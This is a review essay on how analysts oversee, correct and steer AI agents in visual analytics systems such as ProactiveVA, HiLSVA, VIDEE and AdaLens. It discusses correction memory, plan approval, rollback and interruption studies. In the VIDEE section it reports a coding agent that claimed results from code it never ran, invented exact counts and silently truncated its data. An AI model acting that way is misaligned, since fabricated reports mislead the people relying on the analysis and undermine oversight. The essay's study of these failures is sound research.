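2. Three monitors run in parallel, one for each type of problem. Two of them mainly look for pauses above a set threshold and for repetition, such as toggling a filter back and forth, clicking the same region several times or switching views without getting anywhere. The third compares the analyst's written notes with the data.
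3. When a monitor reports a problem, a language model (DeepSeek-V3) uses the recent actions and their context to infer what the analyst is trying to do. If someone keeps hovering over messages that mention a fire, for example, it may infer that they want to know where the fire is.
4. The agent offers help. Tips about the software appear in the bottom corner of the screen and disappear after five seconds if the analyst ignores them. Offers to continue the analysis appear in a chat panel.
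5. If the analyst accepts, the agent reads data, selects regions and sets filters one step at a time. It displays its reasoning as it works, marks its findings on the charts and saves them as notes.

ProactiveVA uses the threshold and the model's judgement to decide when to step in, rather than a calculation like Horvitz's. The analyst can adjust a frequency slider or switch off any of the three kinds of help. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future systems could use a measure of the model's confidence to choose between acting and asking.

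At its best, the agent finds a problem that the analyst has missed. In one case study, a member of the research team selected a region on the map, found few messages there and kept trying other regions. The agent advised her to deselect the region to bring back messages with no location attached, which the filter had removed without warning. These included reports of a burning building. She later noted that the fire began at 18:45, and the agent pointed out that the first messages about it dated from 18:42.

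In the user study, ten data science postgraduates did the same 15-minute task with the agent's help. They each reported about four events and 11 details, compared with about two events and 5 details in the first study, and accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.95. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to work with or without the agent, so differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement. On average, participants also copied eight of the agent's suggestions into their notes and added five notes of their own. The higher figures therefore measure what a person and an agent produced together, and are weak evidence of how carefully the person checked the agent's suggestions.

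It is hard to say how often the agent misread people. During exploration, it made an average of 13.5 suggestions per participant, and 8.5 of these went ahead. Participants mentioned six wrong inferences in total, or about 4% of the suggestions. Counting every suggestion that did not go ahead as wrong would give 37%, but this is too harsh because people often didn't notice the suggestions. Neither figure includes suggestions that people accepted even though they had been trying to do something else. In a separate test, two experts rated the agent's data accuracy 4.85 out of 5 on 100 tasks, but the agent was given those tasks and didn't have to infer what someone wanted.

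The agent sometimes inferred wrongly because it was still working on the old task after a participant had quickly moved to a new one. At other times it failed to connect what a participant was doing with what they had wanted earlier, and stray movements in crowded views could also mislead it. Detecting when the analyst changes direction might prevent the first problem. *Ptolemy* (2026) maps the steps of an analysis by meaning and flags a step that greatly enlarges the area explored so far. It does this to help analysts stay oriented, but a proactive agent could use the same signal to decide when to drop its old guess.

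The timing of the agent's help is harder to get right. The pause threshold started at three seconds, and six of the ten participants lowered it to one, three early and three partway through. One later put it back after forming a clearer strategy. So most participants wanted more help, at least for a while, and most did not find the agent intrusive. But if people normally take two to three seconds between actions, an agent with a one-second threshold will treat ordinary pauses as long ones.

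Analysts also pause and repeat actions when they are checking their work carefully. An analyst who suspects that a chart is wrong will stop, go back to an earlier view, switch a filter off and on again and compare the results. ProactiveVA associates several of these patterns with confusion or incomplete findings. An offer to summarise the data could be welcome, or it could distract the analyst just before they find the error. Zhao and colleagues did not test for this. One participant complained that the agent moved too fast for someone with little visualization expertise. The participant wanted to step in halfway and redirect its reasoning, which the system did not allow.

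### What an agent can observe

How well an agent can interpret an analyst's behaviour depends partly on the information it receives. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar et al., 2025) examines 90 systems containing 207 agents, counting human users as agents. It records the form in which each agent receives information (text, numbers, images or code) and how much of the system the agent can observe. Some agents get a single input, such as a list of the points the user has selected, while others get several inputs or everything in the system.

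They also recorded what causes an agent to observe something. The agent may decide to look on its own, another agent may ask it to, or the surrounding software may pass it information at a set point. In many systems, the analyst can keep working between the agent's observation and its action, so the agent may act on an outdated view of the screen. This fits the complaint that ProactiveVA fell behind when people changed tasks.

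An agent can observe an action without remembering it. It may keep a history of its observations, its own actions, the actions of others and the messages it has exchanged, or it may keep none of these. It may keep them permanently, until the end of the session, or only until its next action. At the parcel company, an agent with access to the current filter but no history can tell that the analyst has selected North, but not that they have switched between North and South six times, which would be a much better clue to what they are comparing.

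Even an agent that observes everything in the system misses what happens outside it. If the analyst calls a depot and learns that its scanners failed in August, the log shows only a four-minute pause. The agent might respond to the pause with a tip about the date filter. It can learn about the scanners only if the analyst tells it.

In a review of systems published up to 2025, Stähle and colleagues found that software agents were generally less aware than people of the data, the task and the other agents. The agents rarely adapted to the user, except in systems designed around learning from labels or rewards. Agents built on generative models tended to retain information only briefly because they relied on single model calls and limited context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Newer agents with longer memories may do better.

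They also looked for agents that tell others whether they are available. They found only two, both software agents, and in one case a person was playing the part of the software. None of the 90 systems let the human user signal that they were busy. A "not now" button seems an easy way to fill this gap, and the agent would no longer have to guess what a pause means. ProactiveVA's slider comes close, but it sets a general preference for more or less help, and whether an analyst wants help may change within minutes.

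### Corrections that persist

An analyst who has told the delivery agent to count lateness from the first promised date shouldn't have to repeat the instruction every Monday. Some systems carry a correction forward within one analysis. In *AdaLens* (2026), marking a finding or a column with "Ignore" steers the agent away from it in later steps. *Ptolemy* attaches the analyst's notes and definitions to the steps they concern and can export them for use elsewhere. *HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026) describes a memory that also carries feedback from one task to the next. The system is for scientific visualization, which deals with physical data such as body scans and storm simulations.

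HiLSVA learns by keeping notes in ordinary language, without retraining its language models. Before each step, it adds the relevant notes to its agents' input. After the step, one agent reviews the result, scores its own confidence and writes down anything that needs clarifying. If its confidence is below a threshold and it hasn't reached its question limit, it asks the user. The system then stores the agent's reflections and the user's answer as new notes. In one demonstration, it applied a colour scheme it had learned from earlier work with the same user. In another, it retrieved expert advice on how to point and scale the arrows in a picture of a tornado.

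The system ranks its notes with a product of four numbers:

$$\text{score}=\text{validity}\times\text{semantic match}\times\text{confidence}\times\text{recency}$$

- Validity is 0 if the note is out of date and 1 otherwise.
- Semantic match measures how close the note's caption is in meaning to the description of the next step, using embeddings.
- Confidence is between 0 and 1. A note based on human feedback always gets 1, while the agent grades the notes it writes from its own reflections.
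- Recency is exp(−*λ*Δ*t*), where Δ*t* is the time since the note was last validated and *λ* sets how fast it fades. Some basic principles never expire and keep a recency of 1.

Human feedback gets the highest possible confidence, but it doesn't always take priority over other memories. Suppose the delivery agent uses the same formula and its next step is to calculate the late rate for each depot. Its memory holds the analyst's correction from some time ago and a recent note of its own from a job on driver rotas, where the revised date was the right one to use.

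| Note | Validity | Match | Confidence | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst: "A parcel is late if it misses the first promised date" | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Agent: "Calculated late rate per depot using the revised date" | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.486 |

The agent's note ranks first because it is newer and its wording is closer to the task. If the system retrieves only one note, the correction has no effect. If it retrieves several, the language model receives both the correction and the higher-ranked note that contradicts it. Suppose the correction's recency took ten weeks to fall to 0.60. Against a competing note with the same score, the correction would have ranked first for about seven weeks and second after that. The analyst would have seen the agent follow the instruction for weeks and then stop for no apparent reason.

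One solution is to treat definitions like the basic principles that never expire. The correction would then score 0.70 and easily rank first. A company could also put the definition in a written specification like the one Lee and colleagues propose, so that it isn't ranked against other notes. Both solutions make a correction harder to lose, which helps only if the correction is right.

An analyst might tell the agent to leave out depot 14 because it was closed in August, when in fact it was open and its scanners had failed. The memory stores this with a confidence of 1. With a match of 0.90 and a recency of 0.95, it scores 0.855. If the agent had correctly noted that depot 14 sent out parcels in August, that note would score only 0.513 with the same match and recency but a confidence of 0.60. The mistake will rank above the correct note until its recency score drops considerably or someone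 marks it as out of date. The analyst probably won't mark it, because they believe it. Every later report will leave out depot 14, so the reports will agree with one another and nothing will look odd.

Storing a correction with a confidence of 1 confuses the analyst's right to decide with the truth of what they say. The analyst has the final say on the choice of colours or the company's definition of "late", but can be wrong about whether a depot was open in August. A better memory would store these two kinds of correction separately and record who gave each one, when and on what grounds. The agent would then tell the analyst if the data contradicted a correction. ProactiveVA already does something like this within a session when it compares an analyst's notes with the data.

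The distinction matters even more for implicit feedback. HiLSVA gives full confidence to feedback that people state, often in answer to a question. If a system stored its interpretation of a drag with the same confidence, it could record a permanent preference for grouping complaints by driver when the analyst had only moved a letter to uncover a label. Such an inference should start with low confidence and gain more only if the analyst confirms it.

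Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on the quality of the feedback, but they did not test what happens when the feedback is wrong. Their user study also did not isolate the effect of the memory, because the mode that used it gave participants a larger role as well. Participants liked the accumulated knowledge, rating its benefit 4.5 out of 5 on average. To test whether it also improves the analysis, researchers could give the same recorded corrections, including some that are deliberately wrong, to versions of the system with and without the memory. They could then count how many later analyses apply the good corrections and how many repeat the bad ones.

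## How is control handed between analyst and agent?

An analyst can give an agent feedback before it starts work, while it runs or after it finishes. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare these options in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*. Feedback before the work starts can prevent serious errors, but people have to know in advance what to say. Feedback during the work can change its course if the person notices a problem in time. Feedback afterwards doesn't interrupt the work, but it comes too late to improve that task.

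HiLSVA, the scientific visualization system with a memory for corrections, lets people step in at all three moments. Ai and colleagues built it on Magentic-UI, an open-source platform on which people and agents share tasks. A lead agent, the orchestrator, turns a request into a plan and gives each step to one of four specialist agents. One searches the web, one handles files, one writes and runs code, and one operates ParaView, a program for visualizing scientific data. The user can edit the plan, approve risky actions, take over ParaView, answer the agents' questions and go back to an earlier step.

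### Editing and approving the plan

HiLSVA shows its plan as a list of steps and begins work only after the user approves it. The user can reorder, add, delete or reword steps directly in the list, without describing each change in a chat.

In one demonstration, a user wants to see how air moves in a simulated tornado. The user asks for streamlines, which are curves that follow the flow from a set of starting points. ParaView scatters these points inside a sphere, and the user isn't sure where to put the sphere, how large to make it or how long the curves should be. The orchestrator proposes a five-step plan that loads the data, sets the background colour and tries three settings:

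| Trial | Centre of the sphere | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (31.5, 31.5, 31.5), the middle of the data | 10 |
| 2 | (31.5, 31.5, 47.5) | 10 |
| 3 | (31.5, 31.5, 31.5) | 20 |

The user can see what the agent plans to try, but seeing what it has left out takes more effort. As Ai and colleagues describe the trials, only the sphere changes, and the maximum curve length stays at 512, although the user was unsure about that too. No trial combines the larger sphere with the shifted position. The data run from 0 to 63 on each axis, and on the third axis the three spheres together cover only 11.5 to 57.5, so no curve starts near either end. A user who doesn't notice these gaps will choose the best of the three trials and may reasonably believe that they have explored the settings, although they could have added a fourth trial in seconds.

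*LightVA* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does most of the planning after the first result. Its agent suggests tasks as buttons, runs the one the user picks, and rates the completeness of its own result out of ten. If the rating falls below a threshold such as eight, the agent explains why and proposes subtasks. The user can change how these are ordered by switching the word between them to "AND" if they are independent and can run in parallel, or "DOWN" if one depends on another and has to wait for it.

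The word that joins two subtasks can change the answer. Suppose the delivery agent proposes to remove duplicate rows and to calculate the late rate. If the word is "DOWN", the agent calculates the rate from the cleaned table. If it is "AND", both subtasks would start from the original table, and the agent would still count some orders three times when calculating the rate. The analyst sees the word but has to work out the dependency from the names of the subtasks.

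Three experts each explored LightVA for about half an hour. One, a specialist in visual analytics, called the breakdown into subtasks the most useful part of the system. Another, who analyses consumer goods and supply chains, warned that the subtasks were not always reliable and wanted the system to explain how it arrived at them. Only three people were consulted, but the second expert identified a real gap, because a plan doesn't normally include the alternatives the agent considered and dropped.

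LightVA's progress display can also mislead. If the user declines a proposed breakdown of a task, the system sets that task's progress to 100%. A task at 100% therefore has no further work planned, but its question may still be unanswered.

### Approving single actions

After the user has approved the plan, HiLSVA still stops before actions that are critical or hard to reverse, such as running generated code. In another demonstration, a user wants to find vortices in a fluid flowing past a half-cylinder. The agent writes a script to calculate the Q-criterion, a standard measure for this purpose, and asks for permission to run it. The formula is

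$$Q=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\Omega\rVert^2-\lVert S\rVert^2\right)$$

where ‖Ω‖² measures how strongly the fluid rotates at a point and ‖S‖² measures how strongly it stretches or shears. If these are 5 and 3, *Q* is 1, and the point counts as part of a vortex because *Q* is positive. If the script had the two terms the wrong way round, *Q* would be −1. The script would run without errors, and the picture would highlight the places where the fluid mostly stretches.

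The user sees the code and a request to approve it, but only someone who knows the formula can tell whether it is right. Ai and colleagues left this task out of their user study because they doubted that novices could interpret the measure reliably. A novice can approve the code without really being able to check it. HiLSVA runs code in an isolated container, so approval adds little protection for the computer and would mainly protect the analysis.

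It is also risky to assume that a step worked because it finished. *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (Vonderhorst, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents ten times on each of 15 ParaView tasks. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, finished every run without an explicit error, but a language model judge scored its work only 69 out of 100 on average.

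They also tested three systems that operate software as a person would, by looking at windows and clicking. The systems scored below 20 out of 100 on average on whole tasks. When the researchers split each task into five steps and started every step from a correct state, the systems passed about 60 to 65% of the steps. If each step had an independent 64% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 11% of the time, which is why long tasks are so much harder. Newer models may do better.

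A perfect supervisor would catch and repair every error before the agent moved on, so each step would start from a correct state. People can't do this reliably because some errors aren't apparent at first. Vonderhorst and colleagues observe that a mistake in a camera position, a colour setting or the order of operations may remain visually ambiguous until a later stage. An analyst could therefore examine a step carefully, approve it and still pass on an error.

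### Taking over the interface

Some corrections are easier to make than to describe. One HiLSVA user starts with a scan of a human foot, and the agent draws the surface of the bones. At the user's request, the agent finds a labelled anatomical picture on the web, and comparing the two shows that the toe bones are only partly visible in the rendering. Asking the agent to fix this would mean specifying exact values, so the user takes over ParaView and adjusts the rendering by hand. The agent and the user work in the same ParaView session, so either can continue where the other stopped.

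The user sees the effect of every adjustment immediately, which is the main advantage of direct manipulation, but how much the adjustments determine what is visible is less obvious. The surface passes through all the points in the scan that have a chosen value, and changing that value can make bone appear or disappear. Adjusting the picture to match a textbook works well for an ordinary foot, but it could hide what the doctor needs to notice in an unusual one.

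When the user hands back control, the agent can read the new settings but not the reasons for them. Similarly, when a user drags a point on a map of documents, the agent can see the move but not why the user made it. If the user added a short explanation, such as "I lowered the value to show the toes", the agent could use it to decide what to preserve if it later has to redraw the surface.

### Answering the agent's questions

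Control can also pass from the agent to the person. HiLSVA's orchestrator can assign a step of the plan to the user, and the system asks for help when a request is ambiguous, when the work departs from the approved plan, or when its confidence is low. After the three tornado trials, it shows the results and asks the user to choose one or request more changes. It later adds arrows showing wind direction and speed, reviews the picture and suggests thicker tubes around the streamlines. The user agrees, and the tube radius increases from 0.1 to 0.25.

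This question about appearance is sensible, but, as with ambiguous requests, an agent asks only about what it has recognised as doubtful. Nothing in the exchange about the tubes would prompt the user to ask whether the starting points had missed part of the tornado. A user who carefully answers every question may feel that they have reviewed the whole analysis when they have reviewed only the parts the agent doubted.

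Worring, Zahálka and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimedia Analytics Model for the Foundation Model Era*, observe that agents tend to follow one strategy for as long as they can but abandon it at the slightest sign of scepticism from the user. They give no measurements, and newer agents may be steadier. If the observation holds, an idle "are you sure?" could make an agent replace a sound method with a worse one. An analyst who is merely curious would do better to ask for the evidence behind the current method.

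### Going back to an earlier step

The tornado user prefers trial 2, but by then the agent has also run trial 3. Clicking once on the earlier step restores ParaView's parameters and view from that trial. HiLSVA can do this because it records its plan and actions at each step, along with the software's state and the resulting image. The user can then change the rest of the plan and continue from the restored step, as this user does by asking for the arrows, so feedback can still improve a result after the agent has produced it.

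Rolling back is easy when the analyst knows which step to return to. The tornado user only has to choose between three pictures. At the parcel company, the effect of a faulty join at step two may not be visible until a chart at step five, and an analyst who returns to step four will still have the tripled parcels. The list of steps doesn't identify the faulty one, so the analyst has to find it. Restoring a session also can't retract a chart that someone has already emailed to a colleague.

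LightVA also keeps a history, and its users can return to the previous step if the current task fails to run. Zhao, Wang and colleagues count only problems that crash the system or make it unresponsive as errors. In their tests, having the model check and correct its own output removed around 40% of the errors they had first identified. They leave factual mistakes largely to future work. A late rate calculated from the wrong rows would not count as an error, so nothing would prompt the analyst to go back.

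### Does more involvement improve the work?

Ai and colleagues tested HiLSVA with 12 people: three visualization experts, four scientists who knew scientific data but had little experience with visualization tools, and five novices. Everyone did the hurricane, foot and tornado tasks, each in a different mode, and the researchers balanced the assignments so that each mode was used equally often. Participants then chose a mode for a fourth task, animating a simulation of burning fuel.

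| Mode | The person's role | Mean time in minutes | Chose it for the last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Minimal intervention | 9.83 | 7 |
| Half autonomy | Can guide the agent, whose memory is off | 11.67 | 2 |
| Mixed-initiative | Can guide the agent, which uses its memory and asks questions | 13.50 | 3 |

The mean time rises with the person's involvement, but the study can't establish that involvement caused the rise. A Friedman test, which ranks each person's times across the three modes and compares the ranks, gave *p* = 0.078. If the mode had no effect, differences at least this large would appear about 8% of the time. Eight people were faster with full autonomy than in the mixed-initiative mode, two were slower and two took equally long, although the tasks differed between modes. Reviewing plans and answering questions almost certainly takes some time, and a larger study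 might well confirm the difference. Ai and colleagues interpret the pattern as a trade-off between efficiency and oversight.

The results are even weaker evidence on the other half of that trade-off, the benefit of oversight. Participants correctly answered an average of 11.75 out of 12 questions about the finished visualizations. Nine had perfect scores, and three novices each got one question wrong. With only three wrong answers out of 144, scores must have been close to perfect in every mode, so even a mode that prevented every mistake would have improved them too little to detect.

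The questions also tested whether people understood the pictures, which they could do without checking how the agent made them. The researchers planted no errors for participants to find and saw no invented data in the recorded sessions. When an agent does a task well, supervising it closely doesn't change the result.

The same point applies to the mode that people chose at the end. By then, participants had completed three tasks with the agent and had good reason to trust it with a fourth. Ai and colleagues suggest that many valued speed on a task they felt the agent could handle. This is a reasonable way to delegate, but the same people might choose differently with unfamiliar data or an expensive decision at stake. Ai and colleagues also suggest that novices may prefer more autonomy because they lack the expertise to guide the agent, but only two of the study's five novices chose full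 autonomy, compared with five of the seven other participants. These groups are far too small to show a real difference.

Participants liked the controls. All 12 rated the ability to revisit earlier steps five out of five, and the average ratings were 4.83 for adjusting the agent's autonomy and 4.75 for reviewing and approving its actions. These ratings measure how participants felt about their control, and the study has no comparable measure of how well they used it.

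Some experts complained that the output was too long and that nothing marked the important parts. In response, Ai and colleagues redesigned the output to suppress the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool calls and present concise results instead. Most users will probably welcome this, but it could make oversight harder, because an analyst who reads only the results will have to go looking for the step that contains an error such as a bad join.

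### Finding errors in a pipeline

Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEE*, did ask participants to find errors. Their system analyses collections of text, and people control its agents in three stages:

- Decomposition. The agent grows a tree of possible plans, two candidate steps at a time. Language models score each candidate for how simple it is, how well it follows from the previous step and how much it contributes to the goal. The user can change the scores, edit the tree and choose which branch to extend.
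- Execution. The system turns the chosen plan into a pipeline, which the user runs one step at a time. The user can inspect and change the inputs, settings and instructions of each step.
- Evaluation. Language models sort the results by criteria that the user writes or accepts, such as whether a summary is too long, and charts show the outcome.

The tree shows alternatives that a single list of steps would leave out. The system combines the models' scores along a path with a geometric mean, so one weak step counts heavily against the plan. For example, steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.67 but a geometric mean of 0.55. These scores are only predictions, because the models give them before anything has run, so a plan can score well and still fail on the actual texts. Both experts in the user study wanted to compare plans by their results.

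The researchers had good reason to keep people involved. They had first given 2,000 news articles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In three of the six multi-step sessions, the agent didn't run its code but reported findings as though it had. One report gave exact but invented counts of how often Anthony Fauci and Kamala Harris were mentioned. In another session, the agent cut off the combined text at a million characters without warning, so it analysed only 500 to 700 of the articles. That model is now old, but a polished report from a newer one could hide the same kinds of failure.

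Six graduate students took part in the study of VIDEE. Two had no experience with text analysis, two had some and two were experts. Each used the system to extract concepts from 100 research abstracts, with a pipeline containing common errors that the researchers had planted. Many looked for errors by considering what each step's input and output should be, and eventually found the cause without outside help.

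VIDEE makes this easier by displaying the unit each step works on, such as a document or a cluster of documents. A step meant to name clusters will go wrong if given single documents, and the agent sometimes mixed up the two in the researchers' own tests. The tripled parcels come from the same sort of confusion. An analyst who expects one row per order and sees "unit: parcel" has a good chance of spotting the faulty join, even without reading code.

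This is the study's most useful finding for designing handovers, but it is hard to say how widely it applies. The participants knew there were errors to find, which analysts normally don't know. Lee, Ji and colleagues don't report how many errors each person found, and they didn't compare VIDEE with another interface.

Participants also behaved in ways that could weaken their oversight. Most preferred to complete one promising plan before looking at others, which kept the number of options manageable but could leave alternatives unexplored. They treated the models' scores as advice and saw little need to correct them, because the criteria were explicit and seemed consistent. Lee, Ji and colleagues compare the participants to managers who listen to consultants and make the final decision, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously compared these scores with human judgement.

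Participants trusted VIDEE's results more than those of systems such as ChatGPT because they could see the procedure. One said that the step-by-step process "looks more convincing". Some extra trust makes sense for people who check the procedure, since it is easier to check than a bare answer. People who don't check it have less reason for that trust, because a pipeline looks just as orderly when it processes the wrong unit.

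### Looking ahead before approving

All these systems ask people to judge a step before they know where it leads. He and Lim (2026) argue in *From Control to Foresight* that this gives people control without the foresight to use it well. The agent may have considered many possible sequences of actions, but the person sees only the one it proposes and has to imagine its consequences.

He and Lim propose simulation-in-the-loop, in which an agent simulates several alternatives before the user approves an action. In their example, an agent planning a trip through several cities proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour connection, and the traveller approves it because nothing seems wrong. Simulating alternatives first would show the traveller that the short connection carries a 30% risk of delay, that a later flight avoids the risk for another $50, and that there is also a flight to a different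 airport.

The traveller's choice now depends on the simulation. With a 30% risk, the extra $50 is worth paying if a delay would cost more than about $167, since 0.3 × 167 is about 50. If the true risk is 10%, the delay would have to cost more than $500. He and Lim warn that language models may invent details, leave out important dependencies or be too optimistic when they predict the results of their own actions. A precise-looking percentage could make the traveller more confident without improving the decision.

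He and Lim have not tested their argument with users, but the parcel company can serve as an example. Their objection clearly applies there, because an analyst who approves "use the revised delivery date" at step two can't see how this will affect the late rate at step five. Their proposal should also work better here than in travel planning, because an agent can run the analysis once with each date, whereas a traveller can't take two flights to compare them. Suppose 700 of the 14,000 summer orders in the northern region missed the first promised date and 420 missed the revised one. The agent can show the analyst that the late rate is 5% under the first date and 3% under the revised one, with both figures calculated from the data rather than predicted. HiLSVA's tornado trials worked in much the same way.

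There can soon be too many alternatives to compare. Five choices with two options each produce 2⁵ = 32 possible analyses. If the agent changes one choice at a time, it needs only six, including the original, but it will miss cases where two choices matter only in combination. He and Lim recognise this problem and discuss how far ahead to look, how many alternatives to show and how much detail to include. They want agents to leave out alternatives that are trivial or nearly identical, but this requires the agent to know which differences matter to the analyst.

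Some evidence suggests that agents struggle to use predictions of what their actions would do. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents with access to a world model, which is software that predicts the effects of an action, hesitated, analysed too much and misinterpreted the simulations. This doesn't show that people would have the same trouble, but it casts doubt on whether an agent could select the right simulated outcomes for them and explain those outcomes.

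A comparison also can't reveal an error that all the alternatives share. If the agent uses the faulty join in both versions of the parcel analysis, it will count some orders three times under either definition of "late". The analyst will see two different rates, and both will be wrong whichever definition they choose. Simulation helps people judge the choices that the agent has recognised, but to find the faulty join they would still need something like VIDEE's display of units or a check on the number of rows.

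### Keeping the two sides apart

After several handovers, it can be hard to tell who decided what. Worring and colleagues propose a model that addresses this for multimedia analytics, the analysis of large collections of images, video, sound and text. They want the channel between the expert and the agents to be "seamless, yet explicitly separable". Work should pass easily between the two, but the design should keep the person's reasoning, the interface and the AI models distinct.

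In their model, specialised agents sit between the interface and the foundation models. These agents turn the person's request into a prompt by filling in a template. The template acts as a contract that specifies what the request must contain and requires the foundation model to return a rationale with its result. The interface then shows the results, the progress of the work and the rationale, including any uncertainty.

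This separation lets designers replace an AI model without rebuilding the interface and specify which part of the system is responsible for each flow of information. They can also decide how much freedom the agent's guidance should leave the analyst. Worring and colleagues distinguish between guidance that offers general orientation, guidance that presents several options, and guidance that the person can only accept or ignore. HiLSVA presented several options with its tornado trials, while its recommendation of thicker tubes was closer to the third type.

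A separable channel could also help after a takeover. At the parcel company, the record might show that the agent removed cancelled orders and the analyst left out depot 14, so a colleague who doubted the result would know whom to ask about each decision.

Worring and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system uses every part of their model, so they could not test it with users. They apply the model to MULTI-CASE, a system for intelligence investigations, and find that MULTI-CASE mostly lacks the rationale the model requires. Adding a rationale would give investigators more to check, but it could rest on the same wrong assumption as the result.

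## How can an analyst follow and redirect a long-running analysis?

A HiLSVA user can read a five-step plan from top to bottom and see how far the agent has got. Progress is harder to follow when an agent works for an hour and pursues several lines of work at once. At the parcel company, an agent might compare carriers, compare depots and check the weather in parallel, then use the results to start four more. The analyst has to keep track of what each line of work found, what data it used and whether it is worth continuing, while new results keep arriving.

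### What goes wrong in a chat

A chat shows everything in one column, in order of arrival. When three lines of work produce results at different times, their messages interleave, and nothing links a conclusion about carriers to one about depots when both relied on the same faulty scans. An analyst who wants to redirect the work also has to describe what they are looking at, as in "the August gap in the depot comparison, not the one you mentioned under weather".

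Three researchers who use agents for data analysis described problems with monitoring and steering long runs during the design of *AdaLens*, a system published in August 2026 to support both. One kept a separate document to track the agent's plans, but its links to scripts and results were loose and sometimes out of date. The same researcher couldn't stop one task without interrupting the whole analysis. Another had to ask repeated follow-up questions to rebuild the context of a promising direction before steering it. The third got little help from current tools when an agent drifted from its goal. All three helped shape the design in weekly meetings over about six months, so their accounts are better evidence of why the system has its features than of how common these problems are.

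Some products no longer make users wait for an agent to finish before sending it a new instruction. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent versions of ChatGPT let people refine a request while a long response is still in progress. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a software assistant that delivers a new message to any running agent the user selects. However, the analyst still has to explain which finding the message is about.

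### Drawing the run as a storyline

Like HiLSVA, AdaLens has an orchestrator that plans the work and hands it to other agents, called workers. The orchestrator also judges progress and writes reports. A worker writes and runs code, interprets the output and tries again if necessary. It then condenses the result into a summary and a set of "atomic insights", which are single findings such as a trend or an outlier, each with its code, plot and output attached. The orchestrator uses these findings to plan the next step. The orchestrator runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the workers on the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

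The main view in AdaLens is based on storyline diagrams, which draw a line for each character and bring the lines together when characters share a scene. In AdaLens, each line represents a column of the dataset. Steps run from left to right, and each plan appears as a card that turns into a summary when its worker finishes. Within a step, a column's line branches to every summary and insight that involves the column, and the branches merge again between steps. The size of a column's label shows how many insights involved it in that step, which measures the agent's activity rather than the column's importance to the question.

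For the parcel company, this view could show how the agent defined "late" without the analyst opening any code. If the line for the revised delivery date runs into every finding about lateness, and the line for the first promised date runs into none, the analyst can see that the agent used the revised date. The view wouldn't reveal the tripled parcels, because the analysis uses the same columns whether the join is right or wrong. The designers acknowledge that shared columns can't show causal dependence or the origin of individual rows. WaitGPT, an earlier tool that draws each data operation and the changing shape of the table, comes closer to what the analyst would need to spot the tripled parcels.

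### Eight controls and their timing

Analysts can steer AdaLens by clicking on the storyline. Three of the eight controls, Focus, Ignore and Elaborate, change the direction of the analysis. The other five manage individual threads, each of which is the work on one plan.

| Control | What it does | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Asks for more work on a summary, an insight or some columns | Next step; running threads continue |
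| Ignore | Asks the agent to avoid a summary, an insight or some columns | Next step; running threads continue |
| Elaborate | Asks for a deeper explanation of one summary or insight | Next step |
| Create | Adds a plan that the analyst has written | Current batch if the orchestrator is already sending out plans, otherwise next step |
| Launch | Starts a waiting thread or resumes a paused one | Immediately |
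| Pause | Suspends a running thread, which keeps its place | Until the analyst resumes it |
| Modify | Rewrites a plan, once the analyst has paused its thread | When the analyst relaunches the thread |
| Terminate | Ends a thread for good | Immediately if the thread is waiting or paused, otherwise after its current operation |

The direction controls add text to the orchestrator's context. Clicking Focus, for example, produces a written request with the selected finding attached, so the analyst doesn't have to describe it. The orchestrator's language model still has to interpret the request, and an Ignore request explicitly allows the model to return to the topic if the main goal requires doing so. Pause and Terminate act directly on the thread, so the model doesn't have to interpret them.

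The timing matters most when the analyst has found a mistake. Suppose the analyst learns that the August scans are incomplete and applies Ignore to the scan times while two threads are using them. Both threads will finish and deliver findings based on the incomplete scans, and the orchestrator may build on those findings in its next step. To prevent this, the analyst must also terminate both threads. None of the eight controls withdraws a finding that has already arrived.

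### Does the agent change course?

A redirected agent may continue its old task. Thakur and colleagues call one form of this "answer-target anchoring". In their example, a search agent has worked out which basketball team Louis Dunbar played for when the user interrupts to ask how many countries the team has played in. The agent looks up the countries but answers with the name of the team.

One study tested small open models on questions that require several facts, asking each question either all at once or as a series of interruptions. Average accuracy across four sets of questions, calculated from the reported scores, fell from about 34% to 11% for a model with 3 billion parameters when the questions came in pieces. For a newer model with 4 billion parameters, it fell only from 41% to 37%. Training on interrupted searches raised accuracy on the interrupted questions to 31% for the first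 model and 45% for the second, so the problem seems to come largely from training models on goals that never change.

Larger models also struggle to adapt to a revised request once they have made changes in the software. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents 60% of the way through 165 web tasks. When the interruption corrected a mistake in the request, the best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed a little over half of the tasks. Some failures probably happened because the tasks were hard even without an interruption, and newer models may do better.

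In one failed run from that study, a user who was comparing walking and driving times told the agent to start from a different place, but the agent left the old starting point in the route form, so its answer still described the old route. A similar failure could occur in data analysis. An agent told to use the first promised date could relabel its chart while the table behind it still held late rates calculated from the revised date. After redirecting an agent, the analyst should check that it has recalculated the earlier results.

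Agents rarely make large changes of direction by themselves. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied 1,338 attempts by agents to improve a language model through further training. Only 74 of 3,557 transitions from one training run to the next (2.1%) changed the overall strategy. In a further experiment, a second agent reviewed the work, and the main agent adopted all 22 of its suggestions about details but none of its 21 about strategy. When a human told the agent once, partway through, to switch strategy, it scored up to 17.44 points higher than when it continued on its own with the same remaining budget.

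Data analysis is a different job, but if agents behave similarly there, the analyst's most valuable contribution may be a direction that the agent isn't considering. Analysts can't introduce one with Focus or Elaborate, because both start from something already on the screen. They would have to use Create, rewrite a plan with Modify or type in the chat, all of which take more thought than clicking on an interesting finding.

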